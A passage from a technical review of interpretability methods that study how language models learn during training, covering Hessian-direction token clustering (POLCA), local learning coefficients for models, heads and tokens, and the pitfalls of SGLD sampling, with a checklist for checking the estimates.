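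The single-parameter method also had many chances to produce a pure cluster, because the researchers applied it to the 50 parameters with the largest values at the end of training. The gap between it and POLCA is narrower on the F1 score, which combines a cluster's purity with the share of carrying tokens it contains. The single-parameter method's purest cluster scores 0.78, and POLCA's scores 0.84.

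Random directions produce a cluster that is 90% carrying tokens, so most of the improvement in purity over exact loss doesn't depend on the Hessian. Perhaps tokens with similar gradients have similar projections along almost any direction. The Hessian makes a much larger difference to hidden breakthroughs, which almost disappear with random directions.

The definition of a hidden breakthrough sets no minimum size, so a small late wobble would count if it were the sharpest turn in the curve. For a falling curve, the paper's formula picks out the point where the drop levels off, but the paper describes this point as the start of the breakthrough.

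### Grammatical groups in Wikipedia

Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied the method to a three-layer, 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, using 12,600 held-out tokens and 30 directions. They removed four directions because the average projected loss rose along them. Twenty-two of the remaining 26 directions had at least one cluster with a simple label.

To label the clusters, the researchers first used a program to tag the part of speech of each token and the three tokens before it. For each of these four positions, the program found the smallest set of tags that covered 70% of the cluster, and rejected labels that needed more than two tags. For example, if punctuation came just before the target in over 70% of cases, the label would be "token after punctuation". The researchers then read the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster and wrote a more specific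 label by hand, such as "comma after parenthetical phrase".

The result of 22 out of 26 is hard to judge without the same count for random groups of tokens, because each direction has several clusters and only one of them needs a simple label. Some labels also recur across directions, so directions and skills don't match one to one. Clusters of repeated line breaks, for example, appear along at least three directions.

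Along one direction, when the projected loss fell on one cluster, it tended to rise on another, and the falls were generally larger than the rises. One cluster contained appositive noun phrases, which rename something just mentioned, like "a physicist" in "Marie Curie, a physicist, won". The other contained similar phrases that weren't appositive, such as items in a list. The model may have been adjusting how strongly it predicted an appositive after a comma, which would help with one kind of phrase and hurt with the other. The researchers didn't see this pattern when they clustered the raw loss curves, where they found breakthroughs only very early in training.

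Neither experiment shows that the tokens in a cluster share a mechanism. Kangaslahti and colleagues checked the groups against labels but didn't ablate or patch any component. They suggest that a direction could show where in the weights a breakthrough happened, but moving along a direction usually changes weights in every part of the network. One way to test a group would be to reverse the model's movement along its direction and see whether the loss rises mainly on that group's tokens.

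### Discarded tokens

The rule against rising projected losses removed an average of 47% of the tokens per direction in the arithmetic experiment and 53% in the Wikipedia experiment. HDBSCAN then excluded more as outliers. A cluster's purity therefore describes only the tokens left after both steps, and a token may belong to a cluster along some directions but not others.

A rising loss can be a sign that a direction is relevant to a token, although Kangaslahti and colleagues interpret the removals as a sign that any one direction is irrelevant to many tokens. If a new mechanism leads the model to expect an appositive after every comma, the list items it gets wrong are good evidence of what the mechanism does. The rule would discard any whose projected loss was still higher at the end of training.

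### Are these the right directions?

The idea of using the Hessian's top eigenvectors goes back to *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), which found that soon after training starts, the gradient lies mostly within the span of a few high-curvature directions, and that these directions change slowly. This suggested that learning might happen along them too.

Later experiments suggest the opposite. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) found that the training loss stopped falling when they restricted each update to the top directions. They saw similar behaviour with adaptive optimizers, the type used to train both POLCA models. In *BSFA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a small transformer and found that it could still learn when they removed the top directions from its updates. Larger steps along the top directions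 mostly made training less stable, while larger steps in the remaining directions could speed it up. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) finds the same split when several workers train copies of a model and periodically average them.

To address this problem, Kangaslahti and colleagues drop directions along which the average loss rises. Collecting directions throughout training should also help, because a direction with high curvature at one checkpoint may be one of steady progress at another. It would be useful to know what share of the total fall in loss the remaining directions account for. If it is small, POLCA could be missing most of what the model learns.

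Even well-chosen directions may not separate the mechanisms. Kangaslahti and colleagues point out that one eigenvector may combine several concepts. If two mechanisms form at the same time and move the weights along the same direction, their tokens will be grouped together. Requiring the directions to be perpendicular is also a problem, because the weight changes behind two mechanisms may overlap. Directions at other angles might match the mechanisms better, but the contributions along them would no longer add up simply.

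### Cost and a possible alternative

POLCA needs closely spaced checkpoints because its formula approximates the path between two checkpoints as a single short step. For the arithmetic model, the paper gives the interval as 20 steps in one place and 5 in another, so there were either 500 or 2,000 checkpoints. The approximation could be poor for the Pythia models, whose checkpoints are mostly much further apart.

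Finding the directions also takes a lot of compute, since each eigenvector requires many Hessian products. Storing 50 directions for a billion-parameter model would take about 200 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Zhou and colleagues estimated the top directions with less compute by applying principal component analysis to the model's recent updates. On their small transformer, the estimates closely matched the directions from the Hessian. Random directions take even less compute, but they would miss most of the late breakthroughs.

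Minniti and colleagues use gradients rather than the Hessian. For each prediction and each layer, they estimate how much a training update should reduce the loss, using the overlap between that prediction's gradient and the gradient for the whole training set. They then break the table of estimates into a few factors, each consisting of a set of predictions and a curve showing when they improved. A prediction can belong to several factors. In a three-layer transformer that had learned to write numbers as English words, this gave 13 factors. In three, nearly all the improvement came before the first saved checkpoint, and in the others it came at various times between about steps 250 and 1,500. They haven't yet tried the method on natural language, or tested whether the factors are stable across training runs and correspond to mechanisms in the original model.

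## Learning coefficients for components and tokens

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how tightly the loss constrains a model's weights. Researchers can estimate it from a single checkpoint, whereas loss curves need many. They usually estimate it for a whole model, but they can also do so for one attention head, one kind of text or, with some reservations, one token.

### The definition

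Let w\* be a set of weights at a local minimum of the average loss L, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above L(w\*). As ε gets smaller, this volume shrinks according to

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC. The multiplicity m affects only the logarithm, which changes much more slowly. If m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to pick out a weight setting whose loss is twice as close to the minimum.

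Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is w² above the minimum. This excess is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the excess is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two weights, u and v, and an excess of (u + v)². If u rises and v falls by the same amount, the loss doesn't change. The settings with an excess below ε form a strip along the line u + v = 0, with a width proportional to ε^(1/2). Within any fixed neighbourhood, the strip's area is also proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2 even though there are two weights. If the excess were u² + v², the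 settings would form a disc of area πε, and λ would be 1.

The logarithm appears when two valleys cross. For weights u and v, an excess of u²v² is zero along the lines u = 0 and v = 0, which cross at the origin. When both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area with an excess below ε is 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ is 1/2 and m is 2.

If the loss curves upwards in every direction, the LLC is half the number of weights. Neural networks have redundant weights, which make the LLC smaller. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) work out exact LLCs for small networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves the output unchanged. A neuron with d incoming and p outgoing weights therefore adds (d + p − 1)/2 to the LLC rather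 than (d + p)/2, as long as the network is narrow enough and the solution has no further symmetry.

Counting the directions in which the Hessian has nonzero curvature would give the same answer in many of these cases, but not for w⁴, which has zero curvature at its minimum. Hoogland and colleagues point out that the Hessian can't distinguish such a weight from one with no effect at all. The w⁴ weight adds 1/4 to the LLC, while a weight with no effect adds 0.

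### Estimating it

Measuring the volume directly isn't feasible for a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead draw weight settings from the localized posterior, average their losses, and compute

λ̂ = nβ( E[L(w)] − L(w\*) ).

We can see why this works by ignoring the logarithm and the pull towards w\*. The volume law then says that the amount of weight space with an excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this by exp(−nβε). The product is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ. For example, if nβ is 30 and the sampled settings have an average loss 0.5 nats higher than the checkpoint's, the estimate is 15.

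The pull towards w\* does change the answer in practice. Along a direction where the excess loss is μw²/2, the estimator gives

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

instead of 1/2. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, set nβ to 30 and γ to 200. With those values, a direction with curvature μ = 100 adds 0.47 to the estimate, but one with μ = 1 adds only 0.07. The true LLC would count 1/2 for both. The estimate therefore depends on how steep the constrained directions are as well as how many there are. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their values are accurate for transformers, but they have some confidence that the estimates rank attention heads in the right order.

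### Stages of training

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC of the 3-million-parameter transformer throughout training. They smoothed the curve and used its plateaus as the boundaries between stages, which put them at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. They then looked for what changed in each stage. Besides the progression towards induction, they found that removing the model's information about token positions hurt its predictions only after step 900.

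The method can be used without knowing in advance what the model is learning, but it only shows when a change happens. To find out what changed, the researchers had to choose a separate set of measurements. They found nothing significant in the last stage, and they expect only large changes to show up as plateaus.

The LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, as the previous-token heads were starting to form, and Hoogland and colleagues don't know why. When Wang and colleagues trained three more copies of the model, some of them showed no such fall. Hoogland and colleagues also saw the LLC fall in another transformer, which learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. That fall has a better explanation. After step 40,000, many of the weights in the transformer's final normalization layer went to zero, so the output no longer depended on many other weights, which would lower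 the LLC.

### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compared LLC estimates with a measurement that doesn't use sampling. They rounded every weight in a model to one of a limited set of evenly spaced values, and found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 nats. The more tightly the loss constrains the weights, the more values the model should need.

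Their argument is that rounding to values spaced h apart locates the d weights only to within a cell of volume proportional to h^d, and this cell should be no larger than the region where the loss is acceptable, whose volume is about ε^λ. This requires about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight.

They tested the prediction on checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher LLC estimates needed more values, and a linear fit had an R² of 0.98 for every model in the main results.

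That figure probably overstates the agreement. The fits leave out some checkpoints, and over the rest both quantities rose during training, so they would have been correlated anyway. It is also unclear whether the relationship is linear in the number of values or in the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values. The argument implies that it should be linear in bits. The paper's introduction describes it that way, but its results describe it as linear in the number of values.

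The argument is only approximate, because a cell with a small volume can still extend outside the region. In the (u + v)² example, rounding u and v separately can change their sum by as much as h. So h has to be about √ε, which takes ½ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, twice what the formula gives.

Even so, such a close relationship would be surprising if the estimates were mostly noise. Ji and colleagues raise a different worry, which is that the usual sampling settings move each weight in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model by several times its own size. The estimates may measure something real about the model without describing the region immediately around the checkpoint.

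### One attention head at a time

Wang and colleagues estimate an LLC for a single attention head by holding all the other weights at their trained values and sampling only that head's weights. They did this for all 16 heads of the 3-million-parameter transformer throughout training, then clustered the resulting LLC curves within each layer. The clusters separated the two previous-token heads and the current-token head from the other five heads in the first layer, and the two induction heads from the other six in the second.

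The researchers had established the heads' roles without using the LLC. They identified the previous-token, current-token and induction heads from their attention patterns. They also ablated each head and collected the 1,000 tokens in context whose loss rose most. A program then checked whether each token completed a repeated sequence, closed a bracket or similar construction, or belonged to a common phrase, and the researchers read examples. They called the remaining 11 heads multigram heads because these heads mostly help predict common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps, such as "prevent ... from".

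The test is therefore whether the curves can distinguish five heads with distinctive roles from eleven others. They mostly can, but the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye, and one multigram head in the first layer doesn't fit well. When the heads were split into two clusters, it was grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads. In the three additional training runs, clusters fitted to the original run sorted most heads correctly. In one run they misclassified a previous-token head as a current-token head, and in another they did not separate the current-token head.

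The final LLCs also make sense as a measure of how much information a head holds. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, had low LLCs, while the heads that had memorised the most phrases had high ones.

Ablation usually takes less compute than estimating LLCs, and it separated many of the same heads. Ranking the heads by final LLC gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the loss that resample ablation caused. The LLC curves distinguished one of the induction heads more clearly, while ablation showed more clearly that the awkward multigram head had behaved differently for much of training.

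It is less clear how well this works in larger models. Ji and colleagues studied how the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to close nested brackets, a task for which they had already identified a circuit by intervention. They examined all 144 of its attention heads and MLPs at all 154 checkpoints. For each component, they measured the trace of the Fisher information, which sums how sharply the model's predictions change as that component's weights change. Changes in the trace between neighbouring checkpoints had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the component's causal effect. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of the tightly constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component, but it didn't track the further growth of a circuit component once that component had formed.

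### One kind of text at a time

Wang and colleagues can also replace the training data with a particular kind of text, both when they draw the weights and when they measure the loss. This should show how much of what a given head has learned is relevant to that text.

The two induction heads ended training with nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on code. Ablating that head harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters more than ablating the other did, as expected from the difference in LLCs. The two heads' LLCs on code also peaked several thousand steps apart, and ablation confirmed that they had developed at different times.

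The same approach led to a mechanism the researchers hadn't been looking for. They replaced the usual loss with a measure of how well the two-layer model could imitate a one-layer model, which can predict only the simpler phrases. The LLCs of the multigram heads in the first layer began to fall after about step 6,500. This suggested that these heads were losing information about simple phrases, perhaps because they were starting to support heads in the second layer.

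To test this, the researchers averaged out the first-layer multigram heads, but let the change reach the rest of the model only through a second-layer head that matches brackets. By the end of training, this raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on brackets that weren't nested. The first-layer heads had therefore come to help the bracket-matching head with the harder cases.

The prediction of some simple phrases moved between layers during training. At step 8,500, a first-layer head was responsible for predicting "ago" after "years". By the end of training, a second-layer head did this instead, a change that a loss curve might not show.

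### One token at a time

The average loss is the mean of the per-token losses, and the LLC estimator depends linearly on the loss. The estimate is therefore the average of one term for each token in context:

λ̂_xy = nβ( E[ℓ_xy(w)] − ℓ_xy(w\*) ).

Suppose nβ is 30 and the data consist of three tokens. Averaged over the random changes to the weights, their losses change by +0.9, +0.3 and −0.3 nats. Multiplying each change by 30 gives the tokens' terms, 27, 9 and −9, which average to 9. This equals 30 times the 0.3-nat rise in the average loss.

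The third term is negative because that token's loss falls, on average, when the weights are disturbed. Training minimises the average loss, and the weights that minimise it needn't minimise the loss on any particular token. Suppose the model confidently predicts "Paris", but the next token is "Lyon", to which it gave a probability of 0.001. Random changes to the weights will often make the model less confident. If they raise the probability of "Lyon" to 0.01, its loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6 nats, while the loss rises on the many tokens where the confidence was justified.

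A gradient alone may not be enough to make a term negative. If a token's loss is a straight line near w\* and the sampled weights are spread evenly around w\*, the rises and falls cancel. The term is negative if the loss curves downwards on average in the directions the sampler explores, or if the samples drift to the side where the loss is lower. For example, suppose one token has loss 1 + 3w² and another has loss 1 − w² near w = 0. Their average is 1 + w², which has its minimum at zero and an LLC of 1/2. Without the pull towards w\*, the estimator gives 3/2 for the first token and −1/2 for the second.

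A true LLC can't be negative, and a single token's term isn't a true LLC even when it is positive. The volume law would require w\* to be a local minimum of that token's loss. If the token's loss slopes in some direction at w\*, about half of the nearby weight settings give it a lower loss than w\* does, so the volume of settings at most ε worse than w\* doesn't shrink to zero as ε does. Counting only the settings where the token's loss changes by less than ε in either direction doesn't help, because the exponent is then 1 for every token with a slope, whatever mechanism predicts it.

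The LLCs for particular kinds of text have a version of this problem too. For example, the trained weights don't exactly minimise the loss on code. Wang and colleagues draw weights for the code LLC using the loss on code, whereas a per-token term uses weights drawn using the loss on the whole dataset. The per-token term therefore measures how the loss on one token changes when the weights change in ways that keep the loss on the rest of the data low.

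A per-token term measures how sensitive a prediction is, but it is a weak basis for grouping tokens, because two tokens could have the same term and depend on completely different heads. Letting only one component vary at a time would give each token one term per component, which could distinguish such tokens.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use a related quantity for single training examples. They study small transformers that classify strings of brackets and can reach perfect accuracy on the training data in two ways, by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. They estimate how giving each example more weight in the training data would change the LLC of each solution. They compute this susceptibility from the covariance, across the sampled weights, between the example's loss and the average loss, whereas the per-token term uses only the average change in the token's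 own loss. The examples that affected the two solutions most differently were strings that almost satisfied one of the rules.

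## Sampling nearby weights and checking the estimates

Researchers usually estimate both learning coefficients and susceptibilities from weights sampled with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at the checkpoint and moves around nearby. How far it moves depends on settings the researcher has to choose, and a bad choice can produce an unreliable estimate that looks reasonable.

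### The algorithm

Starting from the checkpoint w\*, SGLD repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random batch of m examples and compute g, the gradient of their average loss at the current weights w.
2. Draw a list of random numbers η from a standard normal distribution, one for each weight.
3. Change the weights by Δw = −(ε/2) [ nβg + γ(w − w\*) ] + √ε η.
4. Record the loss.

Here ε is the step size. The first term in the brackets lowers the loss, the second pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them from settling at one point. If ε is small enough and the run is long enough, the sampler should visit each region of weight space roughly in proportion to its probability under the localized posterior. Each run is called a chain, and a plot of its recorded losses is called its loss trace.

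Using one step size for every weight is awkward, because a step that suits a weight with little effect on the loss may be far too large for a sensitive one. The RMSprop version keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient,

v_i ← b v_i + (1 − b) g_i²,

and replaces ε for that weight with ε_i = ε / (√v_i + a). Here b sets how slowly the average changes, and a is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Weights with large gradients take smaller steps. Since ε_i scales both the pull and the variance of the noise, the chain still aims at the same distribution, as long as the step sizes change slowly. Strictly, step sizes that depend on the weights require a further correction term, which the pseudocode in *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) omits.

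### What the settings do

The step size can cause large errors even when the chain doesn't diverge. Suppose there is one weight, its loss is a parabola with curvature 10, nβ is 100 and γ is 10. The exact estimate is 0.495, and SGLD diverges if ε is above about 0.004. For smaller step sizes, a formula that Ji and colleagues derive for parabolas gives the estimate that a long run would produce. It is 0.51 when ε is 0.0001, 0.66 at 0.001, and 2.04 at 0.003, which is about four times the exact value.

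Small steps also make the chain slower to explore. Along a direction with curvature μ, a chain needs roughly 2/(ε(nβμ + γ)) steps before its position no longer depends much on where it was. With ε at 0.001 and the other settings unchanged, that is about 2 steps for curvature 10 and 200 steps for curvature 0.001. Reducing γ from 10 to 1 raises the second figure to about 1,800. A weaker pull (smaller γ) therefore requires a longer burn-in, the initial part of the chain that researchers discard.

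Batch size matters because the gradient of a small batch is noisy. If the gradients of single examples have standard deviation σ for some weight, batches of m examples add noise with ε(nβσ)²/4m times the variance of the intended noise. With ε = 0.001, nβ = 1,000 and σ = 1, this ratio is almost eight for batches of 32 and 0.5 for batches of 500.

Raising nβ makes the gradient term larger, so ε usually has to be smaller. The effective value of nβ depends on how the loss is averaged. In one experiment, Ji and colleagues count only the losses on closing brackets but divide by the total number of tokens, so text with fewer closing brackets has the same effect as a smaller nβ.

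The number of steps varies widely between studies. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran 50,000 steps and discarded the first 90%. Ji and colleagues ran two chains per component, each with 100 burn-in steps and 60 further draws, so that they could cover every component of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at every checkpoint. In 90.5% of the cases they could examine, the average loss was higher in the second half of those 60 draws than in the first, so the loss was still rising. Their reported estimates average over all 160 steps, including burn-in. Using only the last 60 would have made the typical estimate 1.89 times as large but barely changed the ranking of the components (a median correlation of 0.994).

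The loss trace reveals some of these problems:

| What the trace looks like | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The loss shoots up or stops being a number | Step size too large | Smaller steps |
| Isolated spikes | Step size near its limit, or very noisy batches | Smaller steps, larger batches |
| The loss is still rising at the end | Burn-in too short, or pull too weak | Longer chains, larger γ |
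| The loss barely leaves its starting value | Steps too small, or pull too strong | Larger steps, smaller γ |
| The loss settles below its starting value | The checkpoint is not at a minimum | Larger γ, or a later checkpoint |
| Chains settle at different levels | Slow exploration, or chains in different regions | Longer chains, larger γ |

When the loss settles below its starting value, the estimate is negative. This can happen even when the checkpoint is very close to a minimum. Suppose the loss is (w − 0.1)²/2 and the checkpoint is at w = 0, where the loss is only 0.005 nats above its minimum. With nβ = 100 and γ = 10, the estimate is −0.04. If the minimum is at 0.2 instead, the estimate is −1.5. The true learning coefficient is 1/2 in both cases. We can infer from a negative value that the chain found lower loss nearby, but we learn very little about how tightly the loss constrains the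 weights.

### Dependence on γ

Even a perfect sampler gives an answer that depends on γ, because a direction with curvature μ adds only ½ · nβμ/(nβμ + γ) to the estimate. Take three perpendicular directions with curvatures 10, 0.1 and 0.001, and set nβ to 100:

| Curvature | γ = 10 | γ = 1 | γ = 0.01 | Limit as γ → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
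| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Estimate | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.5 |

All three directions are constrained, so the learning coefficient is 1.5, but at γ = 10 the estimate is half that. A direction contributes half its full amount to the estimate when its curvature equals γ/nβ. That threshold was about 6.7 in the earlier study of individual attention heads. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark, where nβ is about 72,000 and γ is 1, it is about 0.000014. The two studies also use different losses and networks, and there is no reason to expect their estimates to be on the same scale.

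Changing γ can also change how components rank. Suppose one component has a single direction with curvature 10 and another has two directions with curvature 0.01. At γ = 10, the estimates are 0.495 and 0.09. At γ = 0.01, they are 0.50 and 0.99, so the second component ranks higher. Using the same settings for every component makes the comparison consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that the order matches that of the true learning coefficients.

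Ji and colleagues measured how strong this dependence is in a real model. They estimated the spread of curvatures for all 144 components of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and applied the formula without sampling. The curvatures had no gap between large and near-zero values, which would have made it easy to count the constrained directions, as they had hoped to do. Over much of the range they examined, the estimate grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in nβ/γ, and it never levelled off.

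The units of the weights matter for the same reason. Cullen and colleagues show that the true learning coefficient stays the same under very general changes of coordinates. The estimate does change, because the pull depends on ordinary distance between weight settings. If a weight doubles in size while its role in the network stays the same, a given absolute change has a smaller effect on the loss, and the estimate falls. Weights grow during training, so the estimate can change for this reason alone. Ji and colleagues measured displacements in seven components relative to the weights' typical size, using either the size at the current checkpoint or the size at the end of training. The total curvature followed noticeably different paths under the two scales, with a median rank correlation of 0.60.

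### A benchmark with known answers

No existing theorem guarantees that SGLD samples correctly from a neural network's posterior. The usual proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this fails even for linear networks with more than one layer. For example, with an excess loss of w⁴, nβ = 100 and ε = 0.001, a chain that reaches w = 4 jumps to −8.8 and then to about 127, ignoring the noise and the pull. But under the posterior, w is typically only about 0.2 from the minimum, so a chain that starts there would almost never reach 4. This may partly explain why SGLD works locally even though in theory it can fail globally, but Hitchcock and Hoogland regard its success as unexplained.

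Researchers test how well samplers work in practice using deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in succession. This is equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, but many combinations of layers produce the same one, so the minima have complicated shapes. Mathematicians have worked out the exact learning coefficients at these minima.

Hitchcock and Hoogland test five samplers: plain SGLD, versions based on the RMSprop and Adam optimizers, and two methods that give the weights momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT. They generate networks in size classes from roughly 100,000 to 100 million parameters and place the weights at minima with the lowest possible learning coefficient. They can test more typical minima only in networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, because finding the exact answer in larger ones takes too much computation.

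Each sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size. However, a significant fraction of plain SGLD's runs diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate on average. The RMSprop and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from network to network. Their advantage was clearest at 1 million and 10 million parameters and smaller at 100 million.

On the small networks, the two momentum methods did best overall, ahead of the adaptive versions. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima, but its estimates were too low at the most degenerate ones. The RMSprop and Adam versions consistently gave estimates that were too high at typical minima, for reasons that Hitchcock and Hoogland can't explain. Training may change the shape of the minimum, so an error that depends on that shape could distort comparisons between checkpoints.

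Rank order was easier to get right than absolute values. Hitchcock and Hoogland count how often the estimates put two networks in the correct order. For the two adaptive samplers, the ordering became accurate at smaller step sizes than the estimates did. This supports the common practice of interpreting relative changes in the learning coefficient, but the test may be easy, because the networks in each class vary widely in depth and width, so many pairs probably have very different learning coefficients. Attention heads in one model all have the same number of weights and may be much harder to put in order.

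The benchmark differs from real models in two other ways. Its chains start exactly at a minimum, whereas a language model checkpoint may not be at one. In deep linear networks, the learning coefficient is also always half the number of constrained directions, so the benchmark has no case like the w⁴ weight, which contributes 1/4 to the coefficient.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried plain SGLD and the RMSprop version on an attention head in a four-layer transformer trained on the Pile. The exact answer is unknown there, so they could check only whether the estimates were stable. The RMSprop version gave similar curves over training at a wider range of step sizes, with fewer spikes in the loss traces. They recommend it partly because it failed outright when the step size was too large, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong value. The Adam version was about as accurate in the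 benchmark, but it got gradually worse as the step size increased, with no obvious sign in the loss trace.

### How far the chains move in a billion-parameter model

A stable chain can still sample the wrong region. Ji and colleagues found that weights in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model moved by several times their typical size, and that these movements changed the model's predictions. They report that this happens under both standard settings and their own.

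Their settings for a single attention head show how this can happen. The step size was 0.000025 and γ was 0.012, so the pull toward the checkpoint removed only about 0.000015% of the displacement at each step. Over 160 steps, this pull had almost no effect, while the noise alone would spread each weight by about 0.063. How far the chain moved therefore depended more on the length of the run than on γ.

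A larger γ would keep the chain closer, but a head in this model has about 2 million weights and an MLP has about 34 million, so even a small random movement in each weight can change the predictions. Ji and colleagues found that when the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the chain sampled only from the prior, as if the loss had no effect. In the formula, γ is then much larger than nβμ in nearly every direction, so the estimate reduces to the sum of the curvatures multiplied by nβ/2γ and no longer counts constrained directions.

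They therefore defined the acceptable region explicitly. They measured how much a disturbance changed the model's predictions on the bracket-closing task using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average difference between the log-probabilities that the original and disturbed models give to the next token, weighted by the original model's probabilities. A disturbance was acceptable if the KL divergence was at most 0.02 nats, the loss changed by at most 0.1 nats, and accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points. These limits had to hold both for the closing brackets and for all positions, and also when the disturbance was scaled down to a half and a quarter of its size. No weight matrix could move by more than half its typical size.

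For each of 33 components at each of 154 checkpoints, they moved the weights both ways along 128 random directions, which gave 256 perturbed models. When the typical movement was 2.5% of a weight's typical size, all 256 models were acceptable for 99.96% of the component-checkpoint pairs. This share fell to 88.5% when the movement was 10%, and to 52% when it was 20%. They then weighted the models by how much each raised the loss, instead of running a sampling chain.

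Inside this region the loss was almost exactly quadratic. At the 2.5% scale, the average rise in loss was typically within 0.04% of the value predicted from the curvatures alone. Sampling this close to the checkpoint therefore adds very little to the Fisher information, which researchers can compute without a sampler. Any other information in SGLD estimates at this scale must come from weights further from the checkpoint.

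Ji and colleagues looked for it in the quartic coefficient, which measures how much faster or slower than a parabola the loss rises on average as the disturbance grows. After they adjusted for total curvature, the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step, the quartic coefficient had a median correlation of 0.50 with the wide-ranging SGLD estimate. But the coefficient followed a similar path in most components, so one can learn little from it about what any one component does.

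To close a bracket correctly, a model needs to locate the most recent bracket still open. The researchers trained a linear probe to read the distance to that bracket from the model's activations, and the probe became more accurate over the model's training. The wide-ranging SGLD estimate tracked this improvement with a correlation of 0.46, while none of the local measurements tracked it. However, the estimate's changes from one checkpoint to the next were almost unrelated to changes in the probe's accuracy (a correlation of about 0.05). The estimate seems to follow the gradual development of the skill and may be no use for determining when it developed.

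These results come from one model and one artificial task. Chains in smaller models may stay closer to the checkpoint, but a researcher would have to measure that.

### Covariances need more draws

A learning coefficient depends on an average, while a susceptibility depends on a covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be above or below their averages on the same draws. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) uses one set of draws from a 9-billion-parameter model that scores responses to estimate a covariance for every training example. Reusing the draws saves a great deal of computation, but the number of independent draws limits the accuracy of each estimate.

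An average can be accurate with relatively few independent draws. If the volume law holds, an estimate of the learning coefficient λ from N independent draws has a relative error of about 1/√(λN), which is 1% for λ = 100 and N = 100. Small correlations need more draws. With the same 100 draws, a correlation close to zero has a standard error of about 0.1. If the true correlation between a token's loss and a component's measured quantity is 0.05, it takes about 1,600 independent draws to reduce the standard error to 0.025, half the size of the correlation. A chain needs more steps than that because its successive steps resemble each other.

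Drift affects covariances in another way. If a chain is still moving away from the checkpoint, the losses on most tokens will rise together, even when the tokens depend on different parts of the model. The covariance between those losses will then mostly reflect distance from the checkpoint. Combining chains that settled at different loss levels has the same effect, which is a good reason to compute the covariance within each chain and average the results.

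Covariance estimates can work well in a simple enough setting. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used the RMSprop version of SGLD to estimate covariances in a two-layer linear network, where they could also derive them mathematically. The estimated and derived values rose and fell in a similar pattern over training, and so did the changes in loss when they retrained the network without one example. Language models have no such derivation, so the estimates need other checks.

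### A checklist

- **Repeat the chains.** Run at least four from the same checkpoint with different random seeds. A standard statistic, R-hat, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and is close to 1 when they agree. Ji and colleagues required it to be below 1.01, with the equivalent of more than 400 independent draws. In a separate experiment, they used full-data gradients, a correction for step-size errors, and four chains with 1,024 draws each after burn-in. Only 405 of 630 comparisons passed. Many of the failures were at large values of nβ, where the estimate should come closest to counting constrained directions.
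- **Compare token rankings from two halves of the chains.** For each component, rank the tokens using one half of the chains and again using the other half. The halves should contain different chains, because tokens measured on the same draws share the same sampling errors and can look alike for that reason. If the two rankings disagree, any clusters built on them are unlikely to be reliable.
- **Vary γ.** Try values at least ten times larger and smaller, and lengthen the chains when γ is small. If the token groups survive, they are less likely to be a product of the chosen scale.
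- **Measure how much the predictions change.** Record the KL divergence from the original model at each draw, along with the movement of the weights relative to their typical size. A large change doesn't make the draws worthless, but the results then describe how a substantially altered model behaves.

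## Computing susceptibilities and finding the main patterns in the matrix

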